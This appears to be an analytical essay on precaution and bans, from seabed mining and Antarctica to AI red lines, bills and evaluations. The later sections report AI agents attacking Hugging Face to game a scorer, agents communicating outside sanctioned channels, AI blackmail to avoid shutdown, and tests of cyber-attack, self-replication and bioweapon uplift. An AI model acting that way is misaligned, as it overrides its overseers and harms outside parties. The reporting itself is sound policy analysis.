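In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that, until an international regime was in place, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan voted against. The resolution was soft law, and the countries most able to mine said they did not consider themselves bound.

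This moratorium is a weak precedent for precaution, because its purpose was to protect poorer countries' share of the minerals and it was supposed to end when states agreed on a regime. In 1970 the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, this time with American support and no votes against. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea then created the International Seabed Authority to organise mining there, so states that now want to prevent the industry are working within a treaty written on the assumption that it will exist.

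Nobody mined commercially in the meantime, but the resolution probably had little to do with that. Several consortia tested equipment in the 1970s and lost interest when metal prices fell.

### Unfinished rules and a growing call for a pause

The Seabed Authority has rules on exploration for three types of mineral but none on commercial mining. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations over mining rules will continue into 2027.

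In 2021 Nauru, which now uses the name Naoero, tried to speed up the International Seabed Authority's work on mining rules. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed provisions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can give the Authority's Council two years to finish the rules. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline, but no company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

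The deadline also drew attention to the dispute. In late 2022 eleven countries, including Germany, Chile and several Pacific island states, wanted a pause or moratorium, and France wanted an outright ban, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Momentum Builds to Halt the Commencement of Seabed Mining in International Waters* (2022). In a March 2026 open letter, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, counted 40 countries in favour of a pause, moratorium or ban. By the end of the Authority's meetings in July 2026 there were 46, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The number is still 46, more than a quarter of the Authority's members.

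The 46 do not all want the same thing. By July 2025 France was asking for a pause of 10 to 15 years, Common Dreams reported. Greenland, a Danish territory, offers an example of a fixed term in home waters. Its parliament has asked for a law against seabed mining and exploration until at least the end of 2029, which the government could extend two years at a time, according to Arab News' *Greenland takes a step toward banning deep-sea mining*. Others would make the length of the pause depend on conditions. Jamaica Gleaner's *Deep-sea mining and the risks beneath the surface* (2026) lists three:

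- There must be enough peer-reviewed science on how deep-sea ecosystems work and how they would respond to commercial mining.
- Someone must credibly demonstrate that mining need not cause irreversible harm.
- There must be verified evidence that mining would benefit humanity broadly, and not mainly the companies.

Impossible Metals, a company that wants to mine the seabed, argues that signing up to a moratorium essentially means supporting a robust set of mining rules, which it also wants. That fairly describes the position of countries that only want rules first, but it does not fit these conditions, because the Authority could finish its rules without meeting any of them.

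The voting rules only partly help countries that want a pause. The Council has to adopt mining rules by consensus, so a few members can hold them up. But if its expert commission recommends a particular mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of its voting groups. These countries might therefore be unable to prevent a mine even if they block the rules.

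### The United States acts alone

The United States never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure while the Convention was under negotiation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining in and beyond American waters.

In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific (The Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). This area overlaps with areas that the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Naoero and Tonga, are exploring under contracts with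 the Seabed Authority. One of these subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., prompted the 2011 advisory opinion. If the United States grants the permit, the parent company will have used a state outside the Convention to avoid waiting for the Authority's rules.

NOAA has not yet licensed any of this mining. It has certified a separate exploration application from the company, and conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 because the agency had not published the relevant documents, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de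 certification pour la demande consolidée* describes this as another certification decision. Certification means that NOAA considers the company capable and its plans sufficient. The permit comes later, and the company hopes to complete the process by the end of March 2027.

Other firms have followed. Most of the interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. Alberts and Alegría estimate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American applications and licences there cover about half as much seabed as the international contracts do. They also found overlapping claims.

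The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that the Convention's mining system is a contract that binds only its members. Many of the Authority's members reply that only the Authority may license mining beyond national jurisdiction, and that mining without its approval would violate international law. In July 2026 members discussed asking ITLOS for an advisory opinion on the question but could not agree to. The American vote against the 1969 moratorium supports a claim that the United States never accepted limits on its right to mine, but American support for the 1970 declaration weakens that claim.

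The United States is also leasing seabed in its own waters, where the dispute about the Authority does not arise. In November 2026 it auctioned exploration rights to more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for $6 million, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Three days earlier Jill Otake, a federal judge in Hawaii, had invalidated the environmental review because it covered only the sale of the leases and not the mining that might follow. "As extinction is permanent, caution and foresight before acting are necessary," she wrote, as Common Dreams' *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss* reports. She was applying the Endangered Species Act, but her reasoning is close to the precautionary approach because it required the agency to consider harm from an activity that nobody had yet proposed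 in detail.

### Does precaution require a moratorium?

In July 2026, Surangel Whipps Jr., the president of Palau, urged the Seabed Authority's Assembly to support a pause on mining. He argued that "wisdom demands patience" where uncertainty is profound and the consequences may be irreversible, especially when there are other ways to obtain the metals. The Republic of the Congo added that nobody had shown mining to be compatible with effective protection of the sea.

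There is good evidence that mining machines permanently damage the seabed they pass over. Animals live attached to the nodules, which take millions of years to grow, so collecting nodules removes habitat that will not return on a human timescale. In 1989 German scientists dragged a plough across about 11 square kilometres of seabed off Peru to imitate mining. When researchers returned 26 years later, the tracks were still clearly visible and microbes in them were much less active than those nearby. In 2022 The Metals Company tested a collecting machine in the Pacific, and biologists later found 37% fewer small animals and 32% fewer species in its tracks.

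Supporters of a pause also cite weaker evidence. The International Union for Conservation of Nature told the Assembly that 62% of the molluscs it had assessed at hydrothermal vents are threatened with extinction because of the potential effects of mining. That is relevant to plans to mine the sulphide deposits around vents, but most current applications are for nodules, which lie elsewhere. The figure is also based on mining that might happen, so it is not independent evidence that mining will happen.

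Companies can find some support in similar research. The 2022 trial did not reduce the number of animals where the sediment plume settled, although it changed the balance between species. At a site where another company had tested equipment in 1979, researchers found 44 years later that some animals had returned to the tracks and the plume had left little lasting effect. Those who favour seabed mining also argue that it would do less harm than mining on land. That comparison matters only to the extent that seabed metals would replace metals from land rather than add to them. The tests covered only tiny areas. The Deep-Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists and other experts, told delegates that it remained uncertain how far the effects would spread, how they would accumulate and whether ecosystems would recover.

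Naoero's legal reply is that neither the Convention nor the 1994 agreement provides for a moratorium, and that the precautionary approach "is not a license for indefinite prohibition". Michael Lodge, a former head of the Authority, and Philomène Verlaan made a stronger claim in support of mining in 2018, writing that the international community had settled long ago whether it should happen. In *Implementing the Precautionary Approach for Seabed Mining*, Makgill, Jaeckel and MacMaster (2024) answer that the 2011 opinion identified many obligations that must be met first, and that treating mining as settled in every case could violate the duty to protect the sea. They are right that agreeing to regulate an activity does not mean promising every applicant a permit. But they also want precautionary measures to be proportionate, which supports strict regulation at least as well as a moratorium.

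*Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle to Deep Sea Minerals Mining*, a discussion paper for Pacific island governments, similarly says that precautionary measures can range from a moratorium to monitoring alone, depending on how much harm and uncertainty a society will accept. The paper also corrects a version of Principle 15 that was circulating in the region, which said that a lack of full scientific data was no reason to postpone *development*. The actual principle says it is no reason to postpone protective measures, so the altered version reverses its meaning.

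A pause until the Authority has adequate rules is the easiest to justify. Jaeckel found in 2017 that limits on acceptable harm were missing, and they were still under discussion in July 2026. If the Authority approved a mine before setting those limits, it would have no standard for judging whether the harm was acceptable.

Keeping a moratorium after good rules were in place would need a further argument, because the Authority could instead permit one small mine, leave large areas untouched, and stop the work if the damage exceeded a limit. Supporters of a moratorium would have to show that this is too dangerous, perhaps because harm would spread undetected or because governments would not stop a mine once investors had paid for it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that nodules do not grow back. If any permanent loss of habitat counts as irreversible harm, the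 second condition in the Gleaner's list can never be met, and the moratorium is a permanent ban. If a limited loss is acceptable, states still have to agree on how much.

In July 2026 Vanuatu asked the Assembly to consider when the evidence would be adequate. In informal talks, delegates distinguished the "best available science", which exists at any time, from "sufficient scientific evidence", which may not yet exist, but they did not agree on what would be sufficient.

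A long pause may also slow the research that could end it. Companies collect much of the data about the areas they hope to mine. Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Authority's expert commission, reported that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. Governments could pay for the research, as Portugal and France have urged, but a pause does not require them to.

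### Why one ban held and the other stayed contested

The most obvious difference is the level of commercial interest. When Antarctic mining was banned, there were no known deposits and no companies waiting for permits. On the seabed, firms have already mapped the nodules, tested machines and raised capital, and several governments regard the metals as a matter of national security. With each year of exploration, the number of people who would lose from a ban has grown.

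The consent of the states able to mine matters at least as much. The states best able to mine Antarctica, including the United States, had accepted the ban by October 1991. The General Assembly passed the 1969 seabed moratorium over the objections of the states best able to mine there, but it had no power to bind them, and the United States never joined the treaty that replaced the moratorium.

The treaties also have opposite defaults. The Antarctic ban continues unless governments agree to lift it, so a state that supports the ban only has to refuse. At the Seabed Authority, a state that opposes mining has to keep persuading others to delay something their treaty was written to permit. Some developing countries also expect income from seabed mining. In July 2026 Uganda reminded delegates that the rules are meant to enable mining, not to defer it indefinitely.

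Nobody has yet had a strong financial reason to break the Antarctic mining ban, so its record does not show that states behaved better there than over the deep seabed. Russian survey ships have collected seismic data in Antarctic waters that would be useful to an oil company, though Russia says the work is scientific research, which Article 7 allows. In 2016 the consultative parties, including Russia, reaffirmed their commitment to the ban. A large, accessible oil field would test the ban far more severely.

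The Antarctic case still answers part of the objection that banning an AI capability before it exists is premature. States banned mining there before they knew what lay under the ice, and their ignorance made agreement easier because no government knew of valuable deposits it would be giving up. But the drafters could describe the banned activity in one sentence because they already knew what mining was. People had mined on land for thousands of years, and the uncertainty was about its effects in a new place.

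## Where AI laws and red-line appeals invoke precaution

Drafters of an AI ban cannot assume, as the Antarctic negotiators could, that everyone knows which activity they mean. They also have to explain why states should act without proof. Several AI texts justify this by citing precaution, but none of them is a binding ban. The binding laws prohibit uses of AI that people already understand, and their prohibitions do not rely on precaution. The most ambitious proposals would ban developing systems that do not exist yet, and they mostly use precautionary reasoning without naming it.

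### Texts that name precaution

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which acknowledged that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. An annex contains a voluntary code of conduct that asks robotics engineers to follow the precautionary principle by anticipating how their work might affect safety and taking proportionate precautions, while still encouraging progress. The code does not require anyone to prove that a robot is safe before building it. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation but was not itself law.

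UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is stricter, but only in its chapter on the environment. That chapter calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it. Without such evidence, governments should favour the precautionary principle, and nobody should use AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to use the system. The rule's place in the environment chapter fits Trouwborst's view that precaution belongs to environmental law.

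UNESCO's better-known rule against social scoring and mass surveillance rests on proportionality, not precaution. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents it as a red line that all 193 states have adopted. But the Recommendation is soft law, so it does not legally bind a government that builds a mass surveillance system.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most relevant to models that do not exist yet. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which might harm the public on a large scale. One of the chapter's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the rules) recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, especially when scientific data are too limited or poor to assess a risk fully. It therefore calls on developers to consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading when they identify risks. It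 does not treat such forecasts as grounds for prohibiting anything.

The code's main provisions require the developer to make the case for safety. A company that signs must assess whether its model could escape human control, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or help people make weapons of mass destruction. It must allow a margin for uncertainty and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. It may continue to develop or sell the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it proposes the criteria for acceptable risk itself. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, though the EU's AI Act imposes some duties on developers of such models whether they sign or not.

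Two developers applied similar reasoning to particular models in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, including filters meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer clearly rule this out. It describes the step as precautionary and provisional.

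In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for that level of danger and called this a precautionary approach.

These measures would satisfy most of the European Commission's criteria from 2000. They targeted a specific danger, were much less burdensome than withholding the product, and could be revised as evidence came in. They also show that leading developers accept that acting before a danger is proven can be reasonable. But both companies had already built the systems and went on to release them, so the examples support early safeguards much more than a ban on development. The companies also chose these measures themselves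 and could reverse them.

### Binding laws that ban uses

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This is the closest that existing treaty law on AI comes to a red line, but it only requires a state to assess whether a ban is needed, not to adopt one. Each state also decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The article does not address scientific uncertainty, since a state may know exactly what a surveillance system does and still consider it unacceptable. The convention also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere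 with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In most cases, a developer could therefore build a dangerous system before the convention applied to it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, banned eight practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, with a few exceptions. For most of these, a regulator only has to show that someone engaged in the practice. For the ban on manipulative systems, the regulator also has to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

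Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act works like the mining ban in the Madrid Protocol, which applies regardless of what is known about mining's effects. Legislators could write it because the practices were already familiar. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 5 does not prevent anyone from developing a capability. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, but banning a capability would take new legislation.

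### Appeals that use the reasoning without the name

Scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on a statement with five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
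- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Several of these lines concern what a system can do, so a developer could violate them before any harm occurred. The scientists also say developers must show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. This reverses the burden of proof, and the International Court of Justice declined to find such a reversal in the general precautionary approach. The scientists' statement does not invoke environmental law, and it binds no government.

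The Global Call adopted the red line on self-replication eighteen months later. It asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines, and its organisers refer to "potentially irreversible harms", which is close to the wording of Principle 15, but they do not cite the principle. Most of their examples would restrict what people do with AI, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons or deploying one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Only two examples would stop development. One covers self-replication and self-improvement, and the other covers systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

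The appeal leaves open who would bear the burden of proof. Its organisers imagine national regulators that license advanced systems and an international body that checks compliance. A licensing system would normally require the developer to show that its system is safe enough. If the international body could act only after finding a violation, the burden would be on its inspectors. The example about persuasion suggests that the burden would be on inspectors, since it covers systems whose abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels".

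In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a shorter and stricter statement that asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the prohibition would last until the public strongly supports the work and scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hunt, 2026).

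The October statement places a heavy burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Uncertainty about safety is enough to keep the ban in place, which makes the statement closer to the World Charter for Nature than to Principle 15. The ban is conditional, so research could in principle end it. But nobody has specified which scientists would have to agree or how to measure their agreement, and evidence alone could not satisfy the condition about public support. The ban also has no end date, unlike the seabed pause of 10 to 15 years that France proposed.

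Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed the Human Rights Council in September 2026. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. As an example, he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

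Türk's example depends on observed behaviour, so it is harder to dismiss as speculation than a ban on superintelligence. But it gives less protection, because a regulator who waits for a system to escape is relying on the first escape being harmless enough to learn from.

Later that month, the Future of Life Institute made the strongest demand for proof of safety. Its *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to license AI companies and to make them "guarantee", before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. It also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had objected to such a guarantee. A guarantee goes beyond due diligence, so requiring one would take a new law.

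### Two bills against superintelligence

Legislators in Britain and the United States have tried to turn such appeals into law. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in the UK. ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted it, calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement" in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel and an essay published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, both make arguments about national security. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. The RUSI essay adds that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

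The UK bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, not by comparison with human intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It would therefore cover a dangerous system of an unexpected kind. But developers could not easily tell in advance whether their next model would qualify, and the Inter-American Court's norm against irreversible damage has the same defect.

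The bill deals with this partly through what it calls precursors, which are resources or inputs that people could use to develop superintelligence. The authorities would monitor and restrict these before anyone had a finished system, because a regulator can inspect a data centre but not the abilities of an untrained model. The choice of which precursors to restrict would matter a lot, since ordinary AI development needs many of the same inputs.

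In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

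The two measures place the burden of proof on different parties. A company seeking approval would have to satisfy the department about its system, whereas a government prosecuting someone for building superintelligence would have to prove that the system met the legal definition. The government would also need that evidence before the system could disempower humanity, because prosecution afterward would be pointless.

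The sponsors have also described the ban's scope in different ways. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A critic could have argued that existing chatbots qualified. The release on the bill's introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A small change in wording could decide whether the ban applied to products already on sale, which is the kind of drafting difficulty McGinnis had in mind.

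Neither bill is likely to pass. The American one would have to get through a Republican-controlled Congress. The British one is unlikely to progress much beyond its second reading, which was scheduled for 13 November 2026, because the government does not support it, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government has left open narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

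### What governments have been willing to accept

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the broadest recent statement by governments. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it when Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September. The signatories want AI to stay under human control, and they ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

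The leaders did not name precaution or propose to ban any capability. Their thresholds would lead to a meeting only after someone had built a system that crossed one. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause because they wanted rules that would still let people benefit from the technology. They also hoped the United States and China would join. Neither had signed at the launch, nor had Britain or France, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

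The United States is the most openly opposed. Aguirre reports that during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Trump's policy depends on companies' cooperation. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Global Call's organisers list Vice President Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but Trump's position makes that support hard to rely on.

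China's position is less clear. The organisers also cite its premier, Li Qiang, as a supporter of binding guardrails. But Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that when the head of Anthropic published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower development, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest they have come to a shared red line, and it restricts a use of AI without limiting what anyone may build.

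In November 2026, governments could have started work on a prohibition on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, another of the Global Call's examples. More than 120 countries met in Geneva, and nearly 100 of them wanted legally binding rules quickly. The conference made decisions by consensus, and opponents included the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The delegates agreed only to spend two more years developing a possible accord, which would not have to be binding.

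The prematurity objection can hardly explain this failure, because some of the technology is already in use. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that a UN expert raised the issue in 2013. Activists now say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The evidence improved over those thirteen years, but the weapons also became valuable to the countries whose consent was needed. Those countries might have refused a ban in 2013 as well. Still, the talks count against the assumption that states will find it easier to act once a capability exists.

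The Global Call set the end of 2026 as its deadline for red lines to be operational, with robust means of enforcing them. Its organisers also described a more modest step for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them. The September leaders' call neither invited negotiations nor launched them.

By late November the main goal remained unmet. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for an international framework to manage AI risks, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails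 for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants safeguards within a year, a deadline about eleven months after the Global Call's.

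## Which of the feared AI capabilities have been shown

The evidence is much stronger for some of the capabilities named in red lines than for others. AI agents have already broken into a company's systems without permission, while nobody has built a superintelligence. A government that must not disregard plausible indications of risk therefore has to consider each capability separately. It can ask whether the harm has already occurred and, if not, whether any system has shown the ability to cause it.

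### Breaking into computer systems

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, could attack computer systems when told to. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which it had to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

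AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed both simulations, the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

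The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access. AISI did not test whether a model would attack a real company without instructions.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for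 a way to cheat the automated scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents joined it even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. These limits affect the details more than the basic finding. A more serious limit is that the agents involved in the incident were already doing hacking exercises, so it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave when asked to write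 a letter.

Some sceptics think people exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caused no cyber catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of disaster. But the Hugging Face attack shows that harm can also begin during a developer's own tests, before any release.

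In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models will behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because of recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that its next leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases in an evaluation designed to tempt it, and that all of those attempts were of low severity. The company credits recent changes in training for this result. If it is right, developers can make models less likely to try to cross boundaries without giving up the capability.

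Unauthorised intrusion is therefore a harm that has already occurred. Because the risk is established, a government hardly needs the precautionary approach to justify measures against a repetition. It does need that approach to justify measures against much larger attacks, such as one that disables a country's hospitals, which the tests and the incident make plausible but do not demonstrate.

### Copying itself

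A model that could copy itself onto other computers might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. It would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), acquire computing power, install itself on the new computers and stay running. AISI tests these steps separately.

In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* calls the increase particularly concerning, but also reports AISI's view that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI had found no evidence of a model spontaneously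 trying to replicate itself.

The tests take place in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors where possible. AISI designed them mainly to rule replication out, since a model that cannot perform the component tasks probably cannot replicate. A model that can perform them may still be unable to replicate. For example, a model that must complete four steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance of completing each and no retries, would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Its chance of success would be higher if it could retry unnoticed and lower if it faced alert defenders.

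These results show important parts of the capability, but not the harm. The latest models tested are from 2025, so the results probably understate what newer ones can do. They are still enough for a plausible indication, because each test corresponds to a step that replication requires and models have become much better at several of those steps.

### Helping someone make a biological weapon

A model might give a person with little training the knowledge to make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory that it describes as the largest public study of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About half could use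 only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. The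 models were from mid-2025, and the researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst frontier models could do.

Studies of tasks done on computers have found much larger effects than the trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is in the practical work, where written advice helps less. A fourfold gain in accuracy on these tasks therefore shouldn't be treated as a fourfold gain in the number of people who could make a weapon.

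Developers' own assessments appear more alarming. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, but this classification is itself precautionary. Writing about another model released the same month, the company said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes that threshold. A government can use the testing behind the classification as evidence, but if it counted the classification as separate proof of danger, it would be using one precautionary decision as evidence for another.

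Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature. It also made errors that users without expertise did not notice.

AI models have shown some of the abilities relevant to known weapons, but no resulting harm has been shown. The evidence is strongest for planning and weakest for laboratory work. It is still a plausible indication of risk, because the trial could not rule out a substantial effect and the computer-based studies found one.

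### Improving itself

AI already helps people write software and run experiments for AI research. Supporters of a red line fear recursive self-improvement with little or no human involvement, which could make AI progress too fast for people to supervise.

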